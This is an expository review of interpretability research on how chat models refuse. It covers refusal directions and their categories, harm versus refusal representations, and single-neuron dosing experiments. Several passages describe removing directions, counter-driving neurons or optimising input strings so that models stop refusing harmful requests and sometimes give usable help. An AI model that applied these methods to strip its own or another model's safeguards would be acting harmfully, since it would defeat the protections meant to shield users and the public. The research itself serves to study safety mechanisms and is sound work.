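Kupfermann and Weiss asked for a well-specified behaviour and a complete response. The crayfish's lateral giant neurons pass the necessity and sufficiency tests only if escape is defined narrowly, and refusal may need a narrower definition too. A chat model may decline to explain how to make a bomb, point out that it cannot book a restaurant, ask what "fix this" refers to, or keep its own instructions secret. If these are one behaviour, a unit that controls refusal should control all of them.

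### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect a refusal, which Arditi and colleagues used for the original refusal direction, is to look for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Another is to have a human or a second model judge whether the reply withholds what the user wanted. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) checked both methods against human labels in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Three of the researchers labelled replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, phrase matching matched the human label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a model that classifies replies, matched it 96.3% of the time.

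The other 49 replies show why a better classifier can't settle the question. Asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs, a model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice and then offered general information. It answered a question about where to take a friend for dinner by asking what food the friend liked. WildGuard labelled both replies as refusals, while the human labellers disagreed.

How researchers score refusal can also influence which direction they find. Arditi and colleagues selected theirs partly by its effect on the first word of the reply. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) instead selects a direction and a layer by comparing internal activity, without looking at the model's output. This keeps stock phrases out of the selection, but researchers still have to define refusal to test the result.

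### Eleven categories and one control

Joad and colleagues sorted requests that a model should decline into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy: two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, such as requests that treat it as a person or ask for something it can't do. Two cover incomplete requests and requests too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

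The team computed a direction for each category using Arditi and colleagues' method, with 32 prompts from that category and 32 harmless ones. The table gives some of the angles between these directions in Gemma-2-9B.

| Pair of categories | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 | 24° |
| Indeterminate and unsupported requests | 0.80 | 37° |
| General safety and treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 76° |
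| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 | 83° |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 | 94° |

Fresh samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines above 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the wide angles.

The team then added each direction while the model replied to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both kinds. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, except the one for incomplete requests, which raised the rates to only 65% and 70% in Llama and left them at 50% and 47% in Qwen.

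The similarity also depends on the strength of the intervention, and the directions produce similar refusal rates only when refusal is close to its maximum. At a strength of 30, less than a third of the one used for these Gemma results, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

The directions differ more in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When the team steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests, all 25 replies to a set of harmful prompts cited the model's own limits. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered this way replied that it had no body. When the team steered along the general safety direction from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, all 25 replies cited safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where replies steered along the direction for treating the model as a person most often cited safety.

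Removal separates the categories more clearly. The team removed one direction derived from safety prompts, then retested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it had originally refused. It still refused at most 15% in each safety category and in XSTest, but 34 to 45% in the other four. So even in those four, the safety direction was necessary for more than half of the refusals, but not for the rest.

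Most of the category directions failed the removal test in Gemma. On 227 refused prompts drawn from all the categories, removing any one of these directions reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of short, clearly refused questions reversed 79% on average. This contrast does not establish separate mechanisms, because two directions computed from WildGuardMix, each with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, reversed 1.8% and 75.8%. The choice of prompts within one dataset therefore mattered as much as the category did.

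### How different directions can share a control

Suppose that two refusal directions each combine a shared component *c* with a component of their own:

r₁ = 0.6c + 0.8s₁ and r₂ = 0.6c + 0.8s₂,

where *c*, s₁ and s₂ have length one and lie at right angles to one another. The cosine between r₁ and r₂ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, an angle of 69°. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever its activity along *c* exceeds 30, while s₁ and s₂ determine the reason it gives.

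Adding either 100r₁ or 100r₂ to a neutral state raises the activity along *c* to 60. Both additions make the model refuse, but it gives a different reason for each. Suppose a request naturally produces the state 100r₂, which is 60c + 80s₂. Removing r₁ subtracts 36r₁ and leaves 38.4 along *c*, so the model still refuses. Removing r₂ leaves nothing. Removing the average of the two directions, scaled to length one, also leaves nothing along *c* for either kind of request.

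Geometrically distinct directions can therefore act as a single control when added but have different effects when removed. Joad and colleagues reach a similar explanation using sparse autoencoders. Their results suggest that all the categories share a core of features, with a tail of other features tied to particular styles. The toy model doesn't explain why removing the direction for incomplete requests reversed none of the 227 refusals in Gemma, since it predicts that removing a category's own direction will stop that category's refusals. The incomplete-request direction can cause refusal, but these results don't show that it is necessary for refusal in Gemma.

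### When removal changes the kind of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma-2-9B refuses as well as whether it does. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". For each kind, they zeroed the 250 features that best distinguished it from ordinary questions, so they intervened on a group of features rather than a direction. A second model then classified each reply as a formal refusal, a deflection (which changes the subject or the framing without openly refusing) or neither.

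At layer 31, zeroing the features for harmful requests changed the replies to 20 harmful prompts from 100% formal refusals to 75% refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. That is 15, 3 and 2 replies. Some outputs replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The removal rate depends on how a researcher counts these:

| Scoring rule | Replies still counted as refusals | Removal rate |
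|---|---|---|
| Keywords: only phrases such as "I cannot" | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| Judge: refusals and deflections both withhold help | 18 of 20 | 10% |
| Keywords: warnings such as "dangerous" also count | Up to 20 of 20 | As low as 0% |

The table assumes that every formal refusal contains a listed phrase and that deflections contain only warnings. Real replies don't always fit these assumptions, and the paper's own scores at layer 20 diverge further than the table's. Zeroing the features for questions about the model cut the keyword score on those questions from 100% to 35%, but the judge still classed 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections. The same intervention therefore has a removal rate of 65% by the keyword score and 10% by the judge.

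A further experiment changed the wording of the refusals but left most of them in place. Khindkar and Povarova took the difference between average activity on harmful and ordinary prompts and added it at the last token of ten questions about the model. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 7.11 per 100 tokens when the difference was added unscaled, and to 10.37 when it was doubled. With random directions of matching sizes, the rate never exceeded 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, Gemma now said that it could not give out information "that could be used to harm others". The word list includes "I cannot provide", so part of the rise comes from more formulaic refusals rather than a new reason for refusing.

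The natural size they measured was about 146. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 at the same layer of the same model, which is within the natural range for a harm direction, though they continued the intervention while the model wrote its reply.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions instead of computing them from averages, as the original method did. The training favoured directions whose removal made the model answer harmful requests without changing its other answers, and whose addition made it refuse harmless requests. This avoided some of the damage associated with the original method. Removing the original direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a trained direction lowered it only to 56.7.

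They then trained cones, each containing every non-negative combination of several directions at right angles to one another. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

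A cone alone doesn't prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose later layers respond only to one direction, *w*, and trigger refusal when the signal along it exceeds 60. A harmful prompt produces a state of 100*w*, and *w* lies midway between two directions at right angles, b₁ and b₂. Removing either b₁ or b₂ halves the signal to 50, so the model answers. Adding enough of either raises the signal above 60, so both directions pass both tests even though the model has only one mechanism. With five such directions, removing one would leave the signal at 80 and the refusal intact, so larger cones are harder to explain in this way.

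Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent either. If *r* and *v* are at right angles, then r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h, so removing *v* leaves the activity of *r* unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute new activity from the altered stream. When the researchers trained a direction at right angles to the original one, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

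They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing one doesn't change the cosine between the residual stream and the other at any layer studied. Training for this property produced several directions whose removal still reduced refusal much more than removing random vectors did, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together steadily increased compliance with harmful requests, and removing four increased it more than removing the original direction did. Removing several directions of the original type, taken from different layers, produced no such gain.

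That joint removal is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but it has two weaknesses. The example replies used in training came from removing and adding the original direction, so training favoured directions that reproduce its effects. The independence test also covers only the last token of the prompt. To check that the directions were not dormant pathways, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text that suppressed one of them, and the strings made the model comply 36% of the time. Input text can therefore change activity along that direction. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so the result does not show that the direction takes part in ordinary refusals.

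Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that the number of directions needed to control refusal depends on the kind of refusal. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For ordinary safety refusals, one direction was enough to induce and suppress refusal, and adding more helped little. Several distinct directions also worked about equally well. But when the prompt told the model to refuse every request, even five directions derived from general refusals did not reliably control refusal.

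In Qwen, removing three or five directions also made replies less coherent, which lowered the success score. By default, the team removed directions only from the middle third of the layers, so the signal may have survived or returned in other layers. The definition of refusal also matters, because a model that declines to explain nuclear fusion when its prompt forbids all answers is following an instruction, which is not obviously the same behaviour as refusing to help build a bomb.

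### Harmfulness and refusal

The original refusal direction came from recordings in which the model refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked instead at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the chat template's closing tokens, they resembled those of other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The team computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the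 two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction triggers refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

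The experiment supports the claim about the harmfulness direction better than the claim about refusal, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction produces "No" even for a request about making a bomb, where the correct answer is "Certainly". When the answer for the cake stays "No", the model's judgement may be unchanged, or the direction may have pushed the model towards that word regardless of its judgement. Neutral labels such as A and B would distinguish these possibilities.

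A reader of the researchers' summary on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since the model has answered it. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal, and that models may or may not have a deeper concept of declining to answer. By the 1978 standard, a unit that produces only the words produces only part of the behaviour. Joad and colleagues' steering results make a purely verbal account less likely, at least in Gemma, where the direction also influenced the reason for refusing.

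Other evidence separates harm from refusal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, reduced refusal-related activity but left the harm signal strong. Training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. But the separation can vary between layers of the same model. According to *HARC* (2026), harm and refusal are closely linked in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and most distinct in the late ones. Removing "the refusal direction" from a middle layer may therefore also remove part of the model's assessment of harm.

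### Three answers on one set of prompts

A single direction may adequately summarise refusal, or several mechanisms may lead to the same kind of reply. The answer may also depend on how the researcher defines refusal.

A hypothetical experiment shows how to tell these apart. A researcher takes 80 prompts, 20 of each of four kinds, all of which the intact model declines. The researcher then removes a direction D, computed from harmful requests, and scores the replies in two ways. If the model no longer declines a task beyond its abilities, it pretends to have done the task.

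| Kind of prompt | Replies with a stock phrase after removal | Replies that still decline after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 2 |
| Task beyond the model's abilities | 5 | 11 |
| Incomplete request | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless question, with an order to refuse everything | 14 | 17 |
| Total out of 80 | 24 | 40 |

Removing D stops at least 18 of the 20 refusals of harmful requests, which supports the claim that a single direction is necessary for refusing such requests. The claim would fail if the model still refused a substantial class of harmful requests after the removal, as happens in the models that Coalson and Hong trained to refuse without their original directions. D does not account for all 80 refusals, because half remain when it is removed. A direction computed from mixed prompts might do better, but the evidence from Gemma is discouraging. In the best case that Joad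 and colleagues report, removing such a direction reversed 97% of refusals in the safety and XSTest categories but only 41% in the other four.

The table doesn't establish that there are several mechanisms, because D might be a poor estimate of one shared direction. The researcher also needs a direction E, computed from tasks beyond the model's abilities. If removing E stops refusals of those tasks but not of harmful requests, and removing D does the reverse, separate mechanisms are the natural explanation. If removing E weakens all four kinds of refusal equally, that is evidence against separate mechanisms. Khindkar and Povarova found the pattern that separate mechanisms predict, using groups of features. Zeroing one group cut refusals of harmful requests, as detected by keywords, to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Zeroing the other group left these rates at 95%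 and 35%. But the second group's effect is much smaller when measured by the judge's scores, and the category directions in Gemma mostly failed to stop refusals of any kind.

If whether refusal has one direction depends on how refusal is defined, the removal rate should change with the scoring rule and the range of prompts. Across all the prompts, scoring by stock phrases gives a rate of 70%, and scoring by whether the model declines gives 50%. For harmful requests alone, the rates are 95% and 90%. Similar rates under every reasonable definition would be evidence against this dependence, and the rates for harmful requests are close to similar. The definition matters much more for the other three kinds of prompt.

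The published evidence fits this division fairly well. "Declining a plainly harmful request" is specific enough for the 1978 tests, and in many ordinary chat models one direction summarises it well, though other directions also work. "Refusal" in the broad sense covers several behaviours whose controls partly overlap, and no direction found so far is necessary for all of them.

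## Driving one neuron: dose, sign and collapse

A direction combines the output of many neurons, so a claim about a single neuron is closer to the claims physiologists make about cells. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) studied the effect of driving one MLP neuron harder and harder. The clearest example is in arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B normally completes "3 + 4 =" with the sum. When Liu drove one neuron hard enough, the model rewrote the problem as 3 × 4 and answered 12. At still higher doses, the output broke down. A product is either right or wrong, so Liu could score these replies by exact match and avoid the disputes over how to score refusals.

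### From dose to alignment

Let *v* be the fixed vector that an active neuron adds to the residual stream *r*. Liu adds *t* extra copies of it:

r(t) = r + tv.

The dose is *t*. In most models, pinning the neuron's activity at a chosen value moves the stream along the same line, so Liu treats adding and pinning as one operation.

Later modules normalise the stream before using it, which fixes its length and keeps its direction. A dose therefore affects these modules only as far as it turns the stream towards *v*. Liu measures this turn by the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the altered stream and *v*.

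Before the intervention, *r* and *v* are usually almost at right angles. They then form the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths |r| and t|v|, and the altered stream is the hypotenuse. The alignment is the side along *v* divided by the hypotenuse:

alignment = t|v| / √(|r|² + t²|v|²).

Dividing top and bottom by |r| leaves a single quantity, the coupling g = t|v|/|r|. Liu calls B = |r|/|v| the neuron's budget, so g = t/B and

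alignment = g/√(1 + g²).

At a dose of B, the added vector is as long as the stream, and the stream has turned by 45°. The coupling is a single-neuron version of a ratio in *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) that compares what a whole MLP block adds to the stream with the stream itself. Measured alignments in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the added vector is at right angles to the stream and that the arithmetic is correct, but it does not yet show any effect on behaviour.

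An alignment *c* corresponds to a dose of gB, where g = c/√(1 − c²). The addition neuron changes the task at an alignment of about 0.3, a dose of 0.31B (0.3/√0.91 = 0.31). Collapse occurs at about 0.84, a dose of 1.55B (0.84/√0.2944 = 1.55). The stream turns by about 17° at the first dose and 57° at the second. The table converts Liu's figures for four neurons in the same way.

| Effect of the dose | Model | Alignment at the switch | Dose at the switch | Alignment at collapse | Dose at collapse |
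|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition becomes multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.31–0.44B | 0.84 | 1.55B |
| Addition becomes multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.33B | 0.84 | 1.55B |
| English becomes Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.34B | 0.84 | 1.55B |
| The model calls simple sums impossible | Qwen3.5-2B | About 0.6 | 0.75B | None in the tested range | None in the tested range |

The usable range is somewhat narrower than it appears from the table. In Liu's arithmetic experiment on Llama, the output had already begun to deteriorate at an alignment of 0.75, or 1.13B.

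Other work supports the idea that small pushes have little effect on a network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream at an early layer of six models, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect and larger ones had much more. Directions linked to a concept, such as gender or wealth, needed less rotation to have a large effect than mixtures of two such directions did. The paper measured internal activity, so its results don't show how large a push should be needed to switch any behaviour.

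### How specific the switch is

Driving the language neuron changed the reply from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Driving the addition neuron made the model give products instead of sums, even after worked examples of addition. As a control for each neuron, Liu drove ten random neurons in the same layer with a matched budget. None produced the target behaviour. The model kept giving correct sums or fluent English, so general disturbance doesn't explain the switches.

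Within its working range, the language neuron changed the first word of the reply, whereas the product never appeared before the eighth generated token, and a larger dose didn't make it appear sooner. A test of only the next token would therefore miss the addition neuron's effect. The threshold for a language switch also depends on how many tokens the model generates. Half the replies had switched to Chinese at the first token when the alignment was 0.28, but it took 96 tokens to reach half when the alignment was 0.20.

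Liu also stopped the drive partway through a reply. Only 8 to 33% of replies then stayed with multiplication, but 83 to 100% stayed in Chinese. The Chinese text already written is enough to explain why replies stayed in Chinese, since the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when Liu supplied a Chinese opening without driving the neuron. So the drive starts the switch to Chinese and the written text maintains it, whereas multiplication mostly needs continued driving.

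Many behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu drove 1,200 neurons, looking for one that would turn ordinary prose into JSON, a structured data format, and found none. A second search scored 57,344 neurons by their effect on the first token and then tested the best candidates. Some made the model open with a brace, the character that starts a JSON object, but none made it produce valid JSON on most prompts. By the 1978 standard, the brace was only a fragment of the behaviour. When asked for JSON, the model produced it on all 6 prompts. A similar search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed.

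### Why large doses destroy the output

Normalisation keeps the stream's length constant, so the stream's original contents shrink as the added vector grows. Normalisation scales them by 1/√(1 + g²), which leaves them at 95% of their former size at the switch to multiplication and 54% at collapse.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that if a researcher adds ever larger multiples of a vector at every position of the prompt, the prediction in the limit depends only on that vector, not on the prompt. This happens because later modules take a normalised stream as input, so what they add stays bounded while the injected vector keeps growing. With very strong steering towards "joy", the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

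The same theory also covers intermediate doses. In a simplified model, the probability of most words rises with the dose, peaks and then falls, and words related to the target concept peak at higher doses than the rest. At some doses, therefore, the concept dominates but the text hasn't yet shrunk to a few words. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same general pattern. The average prediction error rises with the square of the dose, so no dose is perfectly specific, although the damage from a small one may be negligible.

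To find the dose at which collapse begins, Liu drove 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of six models until the text became repetitive or scrambled. In the five Qwen and Llama models, the average collapse dose was between 1.37B and 1.65B. Two more models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, collapsed at 1.79B and 1.38B. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at only 0.31B. That dose gives an alignment of about 0.30, which is roughly enough to change the task in the other models. Liu attributes Gemma's early collapse to nearly all the length of its stream lying along one dimension, so that a vector that is short compared with the whole stream can swamp everything in the other dimensions.

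Gemma-3 also differs in that it normalises the output of each MLP block before adding it to the stream, so a single neuron can't push very far however high its activity. Liu tested four neurons, and pinning never raised the alignment above 0.19. Adding the vector directly to the stream did, but this goes beyond what the neuron itself can do.

The budget indicates only roughly what dose causes collapse. Within individual models, it explained between 25% and 97% of the variation in that dose. Pooling the models raised this to 98%, but Liu discarded that figure because Gemma's much larger budgets produced it.

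### Why fixed doses give contradictory verdicts

Suppose a neuron has a budget B of 20, and the model's behaviour switches at a dose of 0.31B (6.2) and collapses at 1.55B (31). A researcher who drives the neuron at 5 will report that it does nothing, one who uses 15 will report that it controls the behaviour, and one who uses 50 will report that driving it breaks the model. For a second neuron with a budget of 200, all three doses are too small to have any effect, because the behaviour doesn't switch until 62.

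A dose chosen by convention therefore reflects the lengths of *r* and *v* as much as the neuron's influence. The stream's length alone varies roughly tenfold across layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses the same problem by setting the strength of a steering vector as a fraction of the stream's length at each token. This fraction is Liu's *g*, but Liu measures the budget once, on generic text, so the true coupling still varies somewhat from token to token.

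One Llama neuron in Liu's collection makes the model answer arithmetic questions with a fixed preamble. Pinning it at 10 had no effect, but pinning it at 30 or 80 did. Another neuron gave coherent control over a range of doses, but only when driven in the negative direction. Liu found this range by raising the dose gradually. At a fixed dose, the neuron had seemed merely destructive, because every reply changed and none made sense.

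The sign of the dose matters because a neuron in these models can have positive or negative activity, unlike a nerve cell, whose firing rate cannot be negative. The addition neuron and the language neuron change the behaviour only under a negative dose, which adds −v to the stream. For some neurons, a large dose of the ineffective sign collapses the output without changing the behaviour. A researcher who takes the switch point from one sign and the collapse point from the other can mistake a controllable neuron for an uncontrollable one. Liu made this mistake with one neuron and corrected it.

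Scoring can mislead in the same way. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so a phrase counter records it as a lost refusal, and a repeated string of Chinese characters is counted as a successful change of language. Liu therefore counted a switch only if the text was also varied enough to be coherent, measured by the share of adjacent word pairs that differ or, for Chinese, by the variety of characters.

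### Fifteen predictions

Liu mainly claims that a neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if the behaviour switches at a lower dose than the one that causes collapse. As Liu admits, this is close to a definition. It has empirical content only if someone can predict both doses before driving the neuron.

Liu tested predicted collapse points for 15 neurons associated with refusal, in five models. The predictions differed from the measured points by an average of 0.14 on the alignment scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). For neurons in the first four-fifths of the network, the error was about 0.07.

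An error of 0.14 in alignment can mean a large error in dose, because alignment rises more slowly with dose as it approaches 1. A predicted collapse at an alignment of 0.82 corresponds to a dose of 1.43B, while alignments 0.14 lower and higher correspond to 0.93B and 3.4B. A much cruder rule, which predicts an alignment of 0.83 (a dose of 1.5B) for every neuron outside Gemma and 0.30 for those in Gemma, has the same average error of 0.14 on Liu's published figures. The useful finding is that collapse comes at a similar multiple of the budget in most models. Liu's finer adjustments for individual neurons did not reduce the average error in this test.

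The predictions of whether each neuron could control refusal are weaker still. Liu was right about 11 of the 15 neurons, but answering "yes" every time would have been right about 10. One extra correct answer is no real evidence of predictive skill, so Liu treats the error in the collapse point as the main result.

Liu's one-answer advantage over always answering "yes" came from the two Gemma neurons, which Liu correctly predicted could not control refusal. On the other 13, Liu was right about nine, and answering "yes" every time would have been right about ten. Of the four misses, two were neurons so near the end of the network that no dose changed the behaviour while keeping the output coherent, one had an effect just below the cut-off, and one was the neuron that had looked merely destructive. The switch points are also harder to forecast in principle. Liu predicts them from the type of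 behaviour and the layer, and attempts to calculate them from the model's response to small doses failed.

### Neurons that gradients miss

Researchers often look for important neurons by computing a gradient, which estimates how much a very slight change in a neuron's activity would change the output. In a pool of 61 neurons, the gradient ranked the addition neuron last. It ranked the language neuron in the bottom few percent. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of the four that Liu already knew could control refusal, while Liu's own screen found all four. This comparison may overstate the screen's advantage, since Liu had identified the four neurons with related methods.

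Liu's explanation is that these neurons push the stream in a direction that has little immediate effect on the answer, and that later layers change the behaviour only once the push is large enough. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change, so even an accurate one can be useless for predicting what happens at 0.31B.

Gradients do much better with neurons that carry ordinary addition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* tested them on 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found to implement addition in the same Llama model. A score based on gradients recovered 17 of the 28. For related groups that handle questions about months and weekdays, it recovered 13 of 16 and 14 of 15. The score for a neuron with activity *h* is

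|h × ∂(log p)/∂h|,

where *p* is the probability of the model's preferred next token. Because *h* is a factor, a neuron that is almost silent on ordinary prompts scores close to zero, however powerful it might be when driven. For someone who wants to know which neurons the model is using, this is a sensible result.

Ordinary arithmetic also seems to need many neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) kept a chosen group of late-layer MLP neurons intact and replaced the activity of the other neurons in those layers with their averages. Performance on addition and subtraction came close to the intact model's only when the group contained roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. One neuron can apparently redirect the model from one operation to another, but the calculation itself depends on many. Liu similarly interprets the driven neuron as selecting a behaviour that later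 layers can already produce.

### Ordinary activity and experimental doses

Kupfermann and Weiss required the experimenter to fire a cell in its normal pattern. Liu's measurements suggest that tests on most of the neurons fall far short of this requirement. Without a dose, the alignment was about 0.00 in all six models. A neuron with ordinary activity *a* contributes a coupling of *a*/B, which Liu notes is small for most neurons, including most of those selected for their influence. If the addition neuron's ordinary activity were 0.01B, the dose needed for multiplication would be 31 times that activity.

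The experiments seem to show how a researcher can use these neurons, rather than their role when the model works normally. This is an inference, because Liu didn't set out to test that role, and it could be wrong in two ways. The alignment includes everything in the stream that lies along *v*, so other components could be cancelling a neuron's contribution. An average near zero could also hide high activity on a few prompts, perhaps the ones that call for multiplication. Recording the addition neuron while the model completes "3 × 4 =" would help settle the question.

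At least two neurons, both associated with refusal, are exceptions. One in Llama-3.1-8B has an ordinary alignment of 0.36, and one in Qwen2.5-3B has 0.24. Their ordinary activity is of the same order as the doses that change behaviour in other neurons, so the size of an experimental dose is less of a concern for them, though its sign may still be unnatural. The simple formula for alignment also does not hold, because *r* and *v* are not at right angles. With an initial alignment *c*, the alignment is (c + g)/√(1 + 2cg + g²).

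The same reasoning applies to necessity. Removing a neuron by setting its activity to zero is a dose of −a. At 0.01B, this would turn the stream by about half a degree, so by Liu's measure, removal would probably rarely change the behaviour. Liu reports no removal test for the addition neuron. A suitable test would set it to zero and ask the model for 3 × 4. If the model still answered 12, the neuron would not be necessary for multiplication. Unlike the large doses, the vector added in tests of the refusal direction at least has a natural length.

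Keeping every unit within its natural range would not entirely remove the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre even though each coordinate is within its natural range. They found that several common methods move activity outside its natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a dormant pathway.

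An intervention that puts a model in an unnatural state may still work through the model's ordinary mechanisms. Liu and Chen (2026; a different Liu) devised a test for this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. After an intervention, they restricted each later MLP neuron to the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In four unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions by standard methods depended heavily on later neurons leaving those ranges.

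That result is reassuring, with two reservations. When Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in the models, the test caught 80 to 94% of the misleading successes if single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% if only the combination was unusual. They also intervened on the whole stream or a direction within it, so the result may not carry over to one neuron driven far beyond its usual activity. The same check on the addition neuron would show whether the driven model multiplies with its usual mechanism. Liu and Chen add that an unusual mechanism may be acceptable to someone who claims only to control a behaviour.

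### Single neurons and refusal

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that intervening on a single neuron can switch off refusal in seven open models. They use "sufficient" in the weaker sense rather than the 1978 one.

Counter-driving a neuron doesn't show that it is necessary. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 6. The total is normally 12. Removing one neuron leaves 8, so the model still refuses. Forcing one neuron's contribution to −4 also cancels the contribution of another, which leaves 4, so the model answers.

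Counter-driving any one of the three neurons can switch off refusal, yet none of them is necessary for it. If the threshold were 10 instead of 6, removing any one neuron would stop the refusals, so all three would be necessary. Counter-driving gives the same result in both circuits, so finding several neurons that can each abolish refusal this way doesn't show that the model needs any of them. Setting each neuron in turn to a neutral value would distinguish the two circuits.

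A model that loses a refusal also does not necessarily comply. When Liu, Li and Wu removed a group of about 50 neurons, the form of the model's reply changed for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, adding disclaimers each time. Most of the changes were in how the model declined, as in Khindkar and Povarova's experiments on groups of features.

Driving a single neuron can produce a similar gap between removing a refusal and eliciting usable help. In Liu's audit of 24 harmful requests, driving one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B produced fluent replies without a refusal 62% of the time, but none of those replies contained usable help. Three of the six Llama neurons in the audit did produce usable help on most of the requests. Driving one Qwen neuron removed the opening refusal from almost every reply, but when the judge assessed the full replies, it found none that was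 both coherent and free of refusal.

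## Six neurons that choose the word after "an"

Liu's addition neuron changed the model's behaviour only when pushed far beyond its ordinary activity, and Liu reported no test of what happens without it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, deleted neurons rather than increasing their activity. They looked for small groups of neurons that a prediction depends on and that can sustain it without neighbouring neurons.

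The paper's clearest example is a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound, as English requires. The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", at a probability of 75%. Without these neurons, its most likely next word is "crucial", at 33%, which fits the meaning but begins with a consonant sound.

The team found this rule while searching for groups of neurons that influence the model's predictions. They gave the model 10 million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each neuron's influence on the token the model predicted next. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked those that appeared together more often than expected by chance. A clustering algorithm then divided the linked neurons into thousands of candidate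 groups of up to 128 neurons, which the team tested on another 10 million passages.

### Three tests within chosen layers

The tests use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. If *p* is a token's probability before the intervention and *q* is its probability after, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. If the intact model gives one word a probability of 100%, this reduces to −log q for that word. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.2 then means the word's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

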